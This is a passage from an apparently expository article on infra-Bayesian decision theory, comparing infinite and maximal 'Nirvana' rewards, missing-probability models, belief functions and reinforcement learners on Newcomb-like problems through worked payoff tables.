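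Because the agent discounts, a finite Nirvana reward is worth less the later it arrives. If the agent multiplies a reward's value by γ for each step of delay, Nirvana after t steps is worth γ^t times its immediate value. With γ = 0.99, that is 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. An infinite reward remains infinite after any finite delay.

The ceiling matters less to a patient agent that plays the same game repeatedly. Suppose it plays noisy transparent Newcomb every round, with $101 as the highest reward that a round can bring. From its first contradiction onwards it receives $101 in every round. If Murphy mispredicts it in each round until then, it has a 1% chance per round of exposing the error. Its discounted average payoff works out as follows (the calculation is not Appel's):

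| Discount factor γ | Murphy keeps mispredicting | Murphy forecasts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only this round counts) | $2.00 | $99.01 |
| 0.99 | $51.25 | $99.01 |
| 0.999 | $91.99 | $99.01 |
| 0.9999 | $100.02 | $99.01 |

In a single round, a reward of $101 leaves the agent indifferent between its policy and always two-boxing, since both earn $2.00. Once γ is above about 0.9998, Murphy loses more than it gains by mispredicting the agent, because the agent's losses over a few hundred bad rounds are small compared with $101 in every round after them. This is one reason the maximal reward suits learning theory. Kosoy's learning guarantees concern the limit as γ approaches 1, where a fixed chance of exposure per round is enough.

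A ceiling on the reward can also help with agents that randomize, where an infinite reward fails. In the original Newcomb's problem, a reward of exactly $1,000,000 avoids this failure. An agent that one-boxes with probability q then gets $1,000,000 if the forecast is one-boxing and q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 if it is two-boxing. The lower of these payoffs is highest when q is 1, so the agent always takes one box.

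The same ceiling does not work for every problem. In noisy transparent Newcomb, Murphy forecasts correctly only if the reward is at least $9,802, and a reward that large favors coin tosses again. An agent that takes the large box when it is full, and tosses a coin to decide whether to take both when it is empty, would have a guaranteed value of about $148, while no deterministic policy guarantees more than $99.01.

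### What infinity costs in the mathematics

Most of the ugliness arises because operations that are routine for finite numbers cause problems when applied to infinite reward. Appel and Kosoy describe three such problems in *Belief functions and decision theory*.

The proofs by Appel and Kosoy use signed measures, which resemble probability distributions but can assign a negative amount to some histories. Appel and Kosoy compare these negative amounts to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which also appear in intermediate steps but not in final results. Histories that end in Nirvana carry infinite reward, so a negative amount on one would be worth minus infinity. Murphy would always choose it, and every policy would have the same value, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one. Appel and Kosoy therefore forbid negative amounts on these histories, and this exception complicates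 other definitions.

When the agent updates, it keeps a constant for the branches that did not happen. If one of those branches offered a chance of Nirvana, the constant would be infinite and would outweigh everything the agent could still affect. The update rule therefore needs an extra step, in which the agent first discards every distribution that gives Nirvana a positive probability on a branch that the update rules out. This doesn't change the agent's choice, because Murphy would never have picked those distributions.

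The third collision occurs when an agent mixes several hypotheses into a prior. If the hypotheses contain Nirvana, the mixture can violate one of the conditions a hypothesis must meet. The remedy is to remove Nirvana from each hypothesis, mix what remains, and then put Nirvana back. Appel expected these steps to become unnecessary if Nirvana counted as 1 reward forever.

By April 2021 Appel had come to prefer the maximal reward and called the 2020 treatment somewhat embarrassing. The 2020 work had combined an infinite reward with utilities between 0 and 1, so it had to treat Nirvana as a special kind of event. In the later theory the range of the utility function determines the reward, so a contradiction is worth 1 if utilities run from 0 to 1, and infinity if they can be any real number. Diffractor and Vanessa have since marked the notation in their introduction as obsolete and directed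 newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

The change has a drawback, because an infinite reward handles a predictor with any error rate above zero and a maximal reward does not. Appel accepted this. A designer whose agent must play a single round against a very accurate predictor still has a reason to prefer an infinite reward, or to represent the problem without Nirvana.

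### Reward or penalty

A designer could also attach a penalty to the impossible histories, or delete them. To delete them means to give them probability zero and scale up the probabilities of the remaining histories until they total one again. Which of these works depends on how the agent combines the environments. Here are the results for Newcomb's problem, where the averaging agent gives each forecast some positive probability:

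| Decision rule | Plus infinity | Minus infinity | Delete and rescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | **one-box** | tie | **one-box** |
| Best case | tie | **one-box** | **one-box** |
| Average | tie | tie | **one-box** |

The worst-case rule needs a reward for a wrong forecast. With an infinite penalty, Murphy can give either policy a value of minus infinity by choosing the wrong forecast, so the agent is indifferent between them. An agent that judges each policy by its *best* case needs a penalty instead. The best case then has a correct forecast, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. With an infinite reward, the best case for both policies is infinite. An averaging agent can use neither an infinite reward nor an infinite penalty.

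The symmetry between reward and penalty holds in the counterfactual mugging as well as in Newcomb's problem. A best-case agent with an infinite penalty values paying at $4,950 and refusing at $0, as the worst-case agent with an infinite reward does.

Deletion works for all three rules in Newcomb's problem because it leaves only one prediction for each action, so there is nothing to average or minimize. The agent gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both. An evidential agent that gives no credence to prediction errors reasons the same way.

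In the counterfactual mugging, deletion also gives the evidential answer. After the coin has landed tails, the only consistent history for a payer is worth −$100 and the only one for a refuser is worth $0, so the agent refuses. Deleting inconsistent histories before the toss doesn't reliably make the agent pay. If it thinks the predictor is equally likely to expect payment or refusal, the four combinations of coin and forecast each have a probability of one quarter, and each policy is inconsistent with one of the tails combinations. After deletion and rescaling, paying is worth ($10,000 + $0 − $100) / 3 = $3,300 and refusing is worth ($10,000 + $0 + $0) / 3 ≈ $3,333, so the agent refuses. It would pay if it thought the predictor was less than about 49% likely to expect payment.

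These figures are far from the true values of $4,950 and $0 because deletion removes only the histories that reveal the predictor's error. The agent makes no choice on heads, so a payer still counts the history in which the predictor expects a refusal, and a refuser still counts the $10,000 it would get if the predictor wrongly expected it to pay. An infinite reward avoids this problem because it makes Murphy avoid the wrong forecast on heads as well.

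### The anti-Nirvana exchange

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, raised the question of sign in the comments on the introduction by Diffractor and Vanessa. Shah saw no reason the theory had to use the worst case, and suspected that best-case reasoning would give the same results if the rest of the construction changed to match. Shah wondered whether all that mattered was that the agent did not average over things it could not assign probabilities to.

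Shah then asked about an "anti-Nirvana trick", in which the agent gets a reward of minus infinity if the prediction is wrong. Kosoy confirmed that, combined with best-case reasoning, this would produce the same behaviour in Newcomb's problem. Appel first warned, "Don't do that one, it's a bad idea", because an agent that expected the worst would conclude that it would be mispredicted whatever it did, and would stop caring which policy it chose. Shah explained that the proposal was to change the decision rule along with the sign, which removes that problem. Appel had given the same answer to another commenter, who asked whether the Nirvana trick would break under any rule except the worst case. For a best-case agent, the counterpart of Nirvana is to "go to hell" when mispredicted.

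All three were right about the pairing they had in mind, and Newcomb-like problems give no reason to prefer either working pairing. Kosoy uses the worst case because it guarantees a learning agent a long-run payoff, and best-case reasoning offers no similar guarantee.

The coin game with the environments COPY and REVERSE HEADS shows why. The worst case is a lower bound on what an agent earns in any environment in the set. For example, an agent that always says "tails" earns at least 0.5 in both environments. The best case is only an upper bound. A best-case agent prefers to name the side shown because this earns 1 in COPY, but it earns only 0.25 if the real environment is REVERSE HEADS. This agent therefore learns nothing about how much it will earn from knowing that the environment is in the set.

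Shah still had reservations, because people who avoid risk do not usually reason from the literal worst case, and the decision-theoretic results do not depend on risk aversion. Kosoy replied that the worst-case rule is more flexible than it looks. According to Kosoy, an unpublished theorem shows that an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can express virtually any guarantee a designer might want. Kosoy also noted that some other decision rules reduce to the worst-case rule. One is *minimax regret*, under which the agent minimizes the largest possible gap between its payoff in an environment and the best payoff it could have achieved there. The reduction works if hypotheses may depend on the utility function, since one can subtract the best achievable payoff from every payoff in an environment and then apply the worst-case rule.

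Under this subtraction, Nirvana no longer separates one-boxing from two-boxing. In the environment where the forecast is one-boxing, a two-boxer gets an infinite reward, so a one-boxer has infinite regret. A two-boxer likewise has infinite regret in the environment where the forecast is two-boxing, so the two policies tie. Leaving Nirvana out of the benchmark also produces a tie, because each policy is then the best consistent response to its own forecast and has no regret. A rule that can be reduced to the worst case in general may therefore still need its own treatment of impossible histories.

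### What an averaging agent does with a finite value

Infinities leave an averaging agent indifferent in Newcomb's problem, but a large finite value does give it a preference. Suppose the agent has a credence p that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, and write R for the value of both impossible cells. Then:

- one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × R;
- two-boxing is worth p × R + (1 − p) × $1,000.

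If R is large enough, the terms that contain it decide the matter. One-boxing has the larger share of R when p is below one half, and two-boxing has the larger share when p is above one half. With illustrative values of plus and minus $10,000,000, the results are:

| Credence that the forecast is one-boxing | Value in impossible cells | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +$10,000,000 | $1,900,000 | $9,000,100 | take both |
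| 10% | +$10,000,000 | $9,100,000 | $1,000,900 | take one |
| 90% | −$10,000,000 | −$100,000 | −$8,999,900 | take one |
| 10% | −$10,000,000 | −$8,900,000 | −$999,100 | take both |

An agent with the bonus picks the action it thinks the predictor did *not* foresee, an agent with the penalty picks the action it thinks the predictor foresaw, and neither bases its choice on the money in the boxes.

The two cases have different results if the agent knows that the predictor is accurate and bases p on what it expects itself to do. With the bonus, an agent that confidently expects to one-box takes both boxes, and one that confidently expects to take both takes one. The only stable credence is about 52.6%, where the two actions have equal value.

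With the penalty, the agent's initial belief about itself is self-reinforcing. An agent that starts with a credence above about 47.6% that it is a one-boxer takes one box, becomes more confident, and continues. An agent that starts below this figure takes both boxes and becomes more confident that it is a two-boxer. It earns $1,000 each time and never gives the possible million enough weight to switch to one-boxing.

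### The cosmic ray problem

This second pattern can appear without a designer adding a penalty. In the *cosmic ray problem*, an agent chooses between a left path worth 0.4 and a right path worth 0.5. Cosmic rays have a small chance of striking the agent's hardware and reversing its decision. The damage also ruins its later decisions, so this outcome is worth 0.

The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, so it reasons that if it finds itself going right, the likely cause is a cosmic ray. Its expected utility is therefore close to 0 conditional on going right and about 0.4 conditional on going left. An evidential agent goes left, which confirms its belief. The low value of the damaged histories in effect penalizes the agent for acting against its own forecast, and it never takes the better path.

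In 2021 Appel proposed a resolution that uses the maximal reward, 1. When the agent considers an action, it keeps the probability of the histories in which it takes that action and assigns a value of 1 to the remaining probability, which belongs to histories the action would contradict. This *missing probability* serves the same purpose as Nirvana but doesn't require an imaginary observation. If there are several distributions, the agent takes the lowest result.

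Appel tried the rule on three formulations of the problem. The first uses a single distribution, with a 99.9% chance that the agent goes left and is unharmed and a 0.1% chance that a ray sends it right. Going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006. Going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999, so the agent goes right.

That is the better path, but the agent has chosen it for a bad reason. Almost all of the 0.999 comes from the agent not expecting to go right, and the 0.5 at the end of the path contributes almost nothing. In general, if the agent gives an action probability q and expects utility u from it, the rule assigns the action a value of qu + (1 − q), or 1 − q(1 − u). An action with a tiny q therefore scores almost 1, however terrible its consequences are. Appel warned that an agent's confidence that it won't launch nuclear weapons should not become its reason for launching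 them.

The remedy is to use a set of distributions, one for each choice, without assigning probabilities to which is correct. In Appel's second version, the agent goes left for certain in one distribution, and in the other a ray makes it go right for certain. The third version separates the agent's intention from the accident. The agent intends to go left in one distribution and right in the other, and in both there is a 0.1% chance that a ray reverses the decision.

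| How the problem is written | Going left | Going right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution, 99.9% left | 0.4006 | 0.999 | right |
| Two distributions: left for certain; right for certain, with a ray | 0.4 | 0 | left |
| Two distributions: 99.9% left or 99.9% right, with a 0.1% chance of a ray in each | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | right |

In the third version, going right has a value of 0.999 under the distribution that makes going left likely, and 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005 under the one that makes going right likely. The worst-case rule uses the lower figure, which depends almost entirely on where the path leads. If even one distribution in the set makes an action likely, the agent considers the action's consequences. The credit for being unpredictable decides the choice only if every distribution makes the action unlikely. The same safeguard applies to the weapons, because the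 agent judges the launch by its consequences if at least one distribution makes the launch likely.

Appel also gave a reason why an agent should be so uncertain about its own action. An agent can look up its prediction of what it will do and then do something else. It behaves like an adversary to its own beliefs, with extra computing power, and infra-Bayesian theory already models such adversaries with sets of distributions.

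The second and third versions both follow this advice but recommend opposite paths. Appel defends both answers, because in the world of the second version, choosing the right-hand path actually causes the rays. The evidential agent could not represent the difference between that world and one in which rays are a rare accident. An agent with a set of distributions can, but the designer or the learning process still has to determine which set is true.

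## Encoding the same constraint without an imaginary reward

One critic of infra-Bayesianism asked why anyone should add an infinitely good case to a problem if the decision rule will ignore it. A designer who knows that a combination of forecast and action can't happen could exclude it directly. The critic suspected that the agent's choice only reflected what the designer had assumed, and would have found the result more informative if the infinite utility had followed from the theory.

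Kosoy replied that the model doesn't need Nirvana, because it can give every continuation a probability of zero when the agent contradicts the forecast. But Kosoy considered this a detail and thought the critic had missed the role of learning. Ordinary reinforcement learners fail to reach the best reward in some repeated Newcomb-like games, whereas infra-Bayesian learners provably reach it if wrong forecasts have some chance of being revealed. The critic agreed that causal and evidential decision theory neglect learning but was otherwise unpersuaded.

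Appel had already given a partial answer to the complaint that the reward was added by hand. A hypothesis can describe the agent and the world together from the outside, with the agent's policy as one more unknown fact, or it can state what would follow from each policy. An agent needs the second form to make a choice. Appel found that the most obvious conversion from the first form to the second automatically produces an imaginary state of maximum utility. In Newcomb's problem, the outside description contains one-boxers with full boxes and two-boxers with empty ones. To evaluate one-boxing, the conversion keeps the histories in which the agent one-boxes and gives the rest maximum utility, as in Appel's treatment of the cosmic ray problem.

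Crossing out histories is also more complicated in the counterfactual mugging than in the table for Newcomb's problem. If the forecast is that the agent will refuse to pay, an agent that would pay contradicts it only when the coin lands tails. The designer can delete only the tails history, or discard the whole environment for any agent that would pay. Infra-Bayesian theory has a version of each approach.

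### Letting probability disappear

Deleting single histories leaves probabilities that total less than one. A *contribution* is a generalized probability distribution that allows this, giving each outcome a nonnegative number such that the numbers sum to one or less. Brittany Gelb, who in 2025 used contributions to formalize Newcomb-like problems, interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction.

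A hypothesis is then a set of contributions called a *supracontribution*. The set is closed and convex, and whenever it contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one. Gelb describes it as a fuzzy set of distributions. If the supracontribution contains 0.7 times some distribution but no larger multiple of it, that distribution belongs to the fuzzy set to degree 0.7. In an ordinary set of distributions, the degree is always 0 or 1.

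The agent works with losses between 0 (best) and 1 (worst) instead of rewards. The expected loss of a contribution θ is the sum of θ(x)L(x) over all outcomes x, where L(x) is the loss from x. Murphy picks the contribution with the highest expected loss, and the agent picks the policy that minimizes this maximum.

Gelb's model of a repeated problem is a *fuzzy supra-POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model in which the world moves between states that the agent can't fully see. In Gelb's version, the state consists of a hard-coded policy and the observations so far. At the start of each round, Murphy may choose any hard-coded policy. The state then changes as follows:

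- If the agent's action matches the hard-coded policy, the next observation comes from the policy-dependent environment ν.
- If the action differs from the hard-coded policy, the transition returns the zero contribution, so no next state has any probability.
- At the end of the round, Murphy chooses a hard-coded policy again.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes both boxes when the forecast was one-boxing reaches the second case and receives no payoff at all.

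### XOR blackmail with missing probability

XOR blackmail shows how this works when a wrong forecast might go undetected. Gelb assigns a loss of 0 to keeping all the money, 0.001 to paying the $1,000 and 1 to the $1,000,000 of termite damage. There are four cases.

An agent that pays, and is forecast to pay, receives the letter 99% of the time and has termites without a letter 1% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099.

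If the agent is instead forecast to refuse, the letter arrives only when there are termites. The agent then pays, which contradicts the forecast, so that 1% case adds nothing to the expected loss. In the other 99% the house is sound and no letter comes, so the expected loss is 0.99 × 0 = 0.

An agent that refuses, and is forecast to refuse, has a 1% chance of a letter and termites. Its expected loss is 0.01.

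If the forecast is that this agent will pay, the letter arrives 99% of the time. When it does, the agent refuses, and that 99% of the probability disappears. In the remaining 1% there are termites and no letter, so the expected loss is again 0.01.

The highest loss is 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so the agent refuses. On the same scale as before, these are the two policies' average losses when the forecast is correct, $10,990 and $10,000. Murphy has no reason to prefer a correct forecast for an agent that refuses, since the agent's loss is 0.01 under either forecast. With an infinite reward for contradictions, Murphy would strictly prefer a correct forecast.

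The agent refuses only because the missing probability adds nothing to the loss. The first row below shows Gelb's figures, and the other two show the results recalculated under different rules for the missing probability.

| Treatment of missing probability | Highest loss from paying | Highest loss from refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as a loss of 0 | 0.01099 | 0.01 | refuse |
| Deleted, and the rest rescaled to total one | 0.01099 | 1 | pay |
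| Counts as a loss of 1 | 0.01099 | 1 | pay |

Rescaling fails for an agent that was forecast to pay but refuses. Only the histories without a letter survive, which have a total probability of 1%, and the house has termites in all of them. Rescaling their probabilities to total one makes termites certain. Murphy can then threaten a loss of 1 against any agent that refuses, so the agent gives in to the blackmail.

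### What missing probability is worth

A loss of 0 is the best outcome on the scale, so the model still rewards contradictions. To see this, let u(x) = 1 − L(x) be the utility of outcome x and let m be the missing probability. Then:

1 − Σ θ(x)L(x) = Σ θ(x)u(x) + m × 1

The agent tries to maximize the left side, because it is one minus the expected loss. On the right side, each unit of missing probability contributes a utility of 1, just as it would if it led to a Nirvana worth the maximum utility.

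The counterfactual mugging shows the size of this hidden reward. Gelb assigns a loss of 0 to winning $10,000, 1 to losing $100, and about 0.99 to getting $0. If the agent pays and the forecast is correct, its expected loss is 0.5. If it pays but the forecast was refusal, half the probability disappears and the agent gets $0 in the other half, for an expected loss of about 0.495. In dollars, the correct forecast is worth $4,950 and the wrong one $5,000, as if the contradiction had paid $10,000. Murphy therefore chooses the correct forecast, which is worse for the agent by only $50. The agent pays because its worst-case loss is 0.5 if it pays and about 0.99 if it refuses.

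The hidden reward has a ceiling, so it has the same weakness as a maximal Nirvana. In Gelb's noisy version of transparent Newcomb, the boxes hold $1,000,000 and $1,000, and the predictor fills the large box with a small probability ε even if it forecasts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it full. With ε at 1%, taking only the large box when it is full and always taking both boxes each have a worst-case loss of about 0.989 in a single round, so the agent has no reason to prefer either policy.

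Repeating the game breaks the tie. Gelb's agent minimizes its average loss per round, and a contradiction in any round removes the whole run, including the losses from earlier rounds. If Murphy mispredicts the better policy in all n rounds, that policy's expected loss is about 0.999 × 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 0.979 after two rounds and 0.366 after 100. After 688 rounds it is below 0.001, which is roughly the loss when the forecast is always correct. The loss from always two-boxing stays at 0.989 however many rounds there are.

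A theorem in Gelb's formalization covers the general case. It applies to problems that meet a condition called pseudocausality, which transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor does not meet. For problems that meet the condition, the lowest achievable loss in the model converges to the lowest loss in the original problem as the agent becomes more patient. A family of policies that is optimal for the model in this limit is also optimal for the original problem. The theorem does not cover how well an agent does if it plays only once.

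Using losses also makes it safe for a supracontribution to contain every smaller contribution. Removing probability can only lower an expected loss, so Murphy never gains by choosing a smaller contribution. If the agent instead summed rewards and counted missing probability as zero reward, Murphy could always choose the zero contribution and reduce every policy's value to zero.

Researchers in universal artificial intelligence also use probability distributions that total less than one, but they usually interpret the missing probability differently. Their central model is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent that averages over all computable environments. For AIXI, one can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and receives a reward of 0 from then on. Death is then the worst possible outcome if rewards range from 0 to 1, but the best if they range from −1 to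 0, even though shifting every reward by the same amount would not change the preferences of an agent that couldn't die.

Missing probability can also be interpreted as ignorance about what happens next. An agent that assumes the worst about whatever its model leaves open would again count the missing probability as bad. Either interpretation may suit an agent whose observations might stop, but not an impossible forecast. Under the worst-case rule, both give the result in the last row of the table for XOR blackmail, where the agent pays.

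### A separate set of beliefs for each policy

The other way to rule out contradictions is to discard the whole environment for any policy that might produce a contradiction in it. Appel and Kosoy do this with belief functions, which already assign a separate set of distributions to each policy.

They start from the environments with infinite Nirvana and strip out every distribution that gives Nirvana a positive probability. In the counterfactual mugging, this leaves one distribution for each policy:

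| Policy | Distributions left | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | even chance of −$100 and $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 for certain | $0 |

With a belief function, both the heads and tails halves of the wrong forecast disappear, so Murphy cannot choose it. In the model with missing probability, the heads half survived and the wrong forecast was worth $5,000 to an agent that pays, so Murphy could still have chosen it on a different scale of losses. A belief function therefore gives the same results as an infinite reward, including in a single round against a very accurate predictor, while missing probability gives the same results as a maximal reward.

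### Adding Nirvana and taking it out

Appel and Kosoy's translation theorems show that one can also do the reverse and recover ordinary environments from a belief function without Nirvana. The method uses *partial policies*, which leave some of the agent's choices open.

One partial policy for the mugging leaves the answer to the request for $100 unspecified. Its histories end either at heads, with a payout, or at tails, with the request. The belief function allows two distributions over these histories. Both assign tails a probability of 1/2, but the payout at heads is $10,000 in one and $0 in the other.

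Now suppose the agent fills in the blank by paying. The distribution with $10,000 continues normally, because the belief function for paying contains it. The distribution with $0 has no such continuation, since an agent that pays never meets a predictor that expected a refusal. Appel and Kosoy continue it by adding Nirvana immediately after the payment. This restores the even chance of Nirvana and $0 from the original construction.

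(The method also adds Nirvana after payment to the distribution with $10,000. The result is an extra possibility that Murphy will never choose.)

The recovered distributions come from ordinary environments only if the belief function is pseudocausal. This means that if one of the distributions for a policy π contains only histories that another policy, π′, could also have produced, that distribution must also be among the possibilities for π′. An ordinary environment's behavior depends only on the actions taken, so it can't respond differently to two policies that would take the same actions in every situation that has a chance of arising.

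For a belief function that meets this condition, adding Nirvana and then removing it returns the original. When the reward is infinite, removing Nirvana and then adding it back may return a different set of environments. This difference never affects a decision, because two hypotheses have the same worst-case values for every policy and utility function if and only if they are identical after Nirvana is removed, which Appel and Kosoy also prove. With a maximal reward, Appel expected the translation to be exact in both directions.

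These results support the critic on one point, since a belief function without Nirvana already contains everything Nirvana contributes to the agent's choice. Appel treated the choice between the two forms as a matter of taste. People who find Nirvana an ugly hack can work with belief functions, and people who want to think of the agent as living in one of a set of environments can keep Nirvana. Both forms still require someone to specify how the predictor responds to each policy, and neither is compact. An agent that may face 20 different yes-or-no choices has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, and each policy needs its own set in the belief function or its own environment in the original construction.

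### An agent that evaluates whole policies

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent computes the worst-case expected reward for each policy in a finite list and follows the policy with the highest value. Its beliefs can depend directly on the policy, so it needs neither hard-coded forecasts nor Nirvana.

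In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. A policy is a probability p of taking only the opaque box. The predictor reads this probability and has an accuracy α between 0.5, which is random guessing, and 1. It predicts one-boxing with probability

f = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The agent gets $10 whenever the predictor predicts one-boxing, plus $1 whenever it takes both boxes. Its expected reward is therefore 10f + (1 − p), which simplifies to

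p(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α

If α is above 0.55, the reward rises with p, so the agent should always one-box. If α is below 0.55, it should always two-box.

| Predictor accuracy | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 1.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at 0.55 and earned the optimal reward at every accuracy tested.

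The agent learned nothing about Newcomb's problem during these episodes because Aryal and colleagues gave it the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy in advance. They state that "there is nothing to be learned" in this setting. The worst-case rule also makes little difference when the agent already knows how the predictor works. Any agent that calculated the expected reward of each policy from the same information would make the same choice. The experiment confirms that one can program policy-dependent beliefs and that they lead to one-boxing, but it doesn't test whether an agent could learn them.

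It also avoids the question of what to put in the impossible cells. The predictor knows only p, so an agent that tosses a fair coin will sometimes take both boxes when the opaque one is full, even if the predictor is perfect. The $11 it receives is then a real payoff. If the agent always takes the same action and the predictor is perfect, the mismatched cells have probability zero, so their values have no effect.

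This approach works better than infinite Nirvana in problems where randomizing helps. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities it predicts the agent will be in, and the agent survives only in the other. An agent that always picks the same city dies, while one that tosses a fair coin has an even chance of surviving. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent also behaves optimally in this problem and in a variant with unequal payoffs. With infinite Nirvana, an agent with a private coin would also toss it in Newcomb's problem.

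Their agent does learn in another experiment, which has no predictor. It chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays more often. In risky worlds, that machine can also cost the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that they are in a risky world, but the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. The table shows each agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for the world it is in.

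| How often worlds are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.60 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.60 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.60 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.60 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.40 |

(The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the machine that currently looks better. In the rows where worlds are risky 99% of the time, the medians are for runs in risky worlds.)

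The worst-case rule protects the agent from a badly wrong prior, but makes it perform considerably worse when the world is mostly safe. The experiment gives no evidence about whether an agent could discover that its environment contains a predictor.

### Why ordinary learners can end up taking both boxes

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value for each action rather than for each policy. They try actions, record the average reward that follows each one, and increasingly choose the action with the highest average. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what happens to such algorithms when rewards also depend on the policy.

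In this version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds 10 if the predictor fills it, and the extra box always holds 5. The predictor fills the first box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing. If the agent one-boxes 90% of the time, one-boxing earns an average of 9 and two-boxing an average of 14. If it one-boxes 10% of the time, the averages are 1 and 6. At every stage, two-boxing averages 5 more, so the agent does it more often, and the predictor fills the box less often. An agent that settles on two-boxing earns 5 per round, although always one-boxing would earn 10.

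Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it might take has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. If an algorithm's value estimates become accurate for whatever policy it settles on, and it eventually chooses the highest-valued action almost all the time, then it can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to always take both boxes.

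The agent's estimates are usually guaranteed to be accurate only if it keeps trying every action. If it stops exploring, it may never learn that two-boxing would bring more, and it could settle on one-boxing. This would be luck, since any policy that always takes the same action could persist the same way.

In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of algorithm chooses the action that currently looks best, except for occasional random exploration. It never mixes evenly between the two cities, so it can't converge if it keeps exploring.

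Kosoy's claim that an ordinary reinforcement learner succeeds in the original Newcomb's problem is compatible with these results because the two cases have different predictors. If the predictor foresees each action, including the exploratory ones, the agent finds the opaque box empty whenever it takes both boxes, and it learns to avoid doing so. Bell and colleagues note that such a problem fits the standard model of reinforcement learning. Their own predictor knows only the agent's probabilities, so an agent that rarely takes both boxes will usually find the opaque box full when it does. They consider this kind of predictor more realistic for AI systems, because an AI system can choose pseudo-randomly while others predict the distribution of its choices from its source code.

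In their example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which. The experiment may show that careful driving is better. But if the manufacturer then makes every car careful, other drivers may learn this and cut in front of the cars more often. The experiment measured the value of driving carefully on a given day, so it didn't measure how people respond to a policy of always driving carefully.

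The predictor that Aryal and colleagues use also reads probabilities, so taking both boxes would always look $1 better to a learner that assigns values to actions. Against a perfect predictor, a learner that settled on two-boxing would earn $1, while their infra-Bayesian agent earns $10. However, the comparison favors that agent because it received the predictor's rule in advance, while the learners that Bell and colleagues describe have to start from experience.

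### Learning the value of a policy

A learner could avoid the problem by assigning values to whole policies, following each one for a while and recording its average reward. Bell and colleagues report that earlier work on Newcomb-like problems usually took this approach and showed that the agent converges to the best policy among those it considers. They also point to methods that predict reward as a function of the policy, which would in principle avoid the failures they found, though it was unclear how practical these methods would be.

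Kosoy agrees that such an algorithm is easy to find if its speed doesn't matter. One can treat every policy as a slot machine and use Exp3, a standard algorithm for slot machines whose payouts may change adversarially. Kosoy regards this as blind trial and error, which misses the purpose of learning: to find regularities and exploit them. For example, an agent with a million policies should not have to try each one to discover that a predictor is reading its source code.

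A better algorithm would come with a *regret bound*, a limit on how much total reward the agent can lose while it learns. In the exchange with the critic, Kosoy described infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a goal for algorithms to meet rather than a particular algorithm. Some algorithms already had reasonably good bounds for natural classes of hypotheses, including slot-machine problems. None had a bound for the more general models that the counterfactual mugging requires, although Kosoy thought such a bound very likely exists. Planning is another obstacle, because finding the best policy is computationally hard even in ordinary POMDPs.

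The 2026 implementation doesn't fill this gap. It handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems whose state doesn't change. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear, so the bounds don't guarantee that the agent's average loss per round will shrink with experience.

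## Forecasts that the agent never gets to refute

The methods so far make Murphy avoid wrong forecasts by rewarding the agent for contradicting them. They work only if the agent has some chance to contradict the forecast, and in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor it may have none. If the hard-coded policy is to take both boxes on seeing box B full, B is empty, so an agent that would have taken only a full B never sees it full and can't contradict the forecast.

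### Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor

The table shows the payoffs of the four policies when a contradiction brings an infinite reward. (Both forecasts of one-boxing on a full box lead the predictor to fill B, so they share a column.)

| Agent's policy | Forecast: one-box if full | Forecast: two-box if full, one-box if empty | Forecast: always two-box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
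| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | ∞ | $0 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | ∞ | $0 | ∞ | $0 |
| Always two-box | ∞ | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worst case depends only on what the agent does when the box is empty. Murphy forecasts that action correctly, but also forecasts that the agent would two-box if the box were full. The agent never sees a full box, so it never contradicts this forecast.

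Gelb's model, in which contradictions remove probability, ranks the policies in the same order. The loss is 0 for a payoff of $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing.

| Agent's policy | Worst-case loss in the model | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 1 | 0 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | 0.999 | 0 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | 1 | 1 |
| Always two-box | 0.999 | 0.999 |

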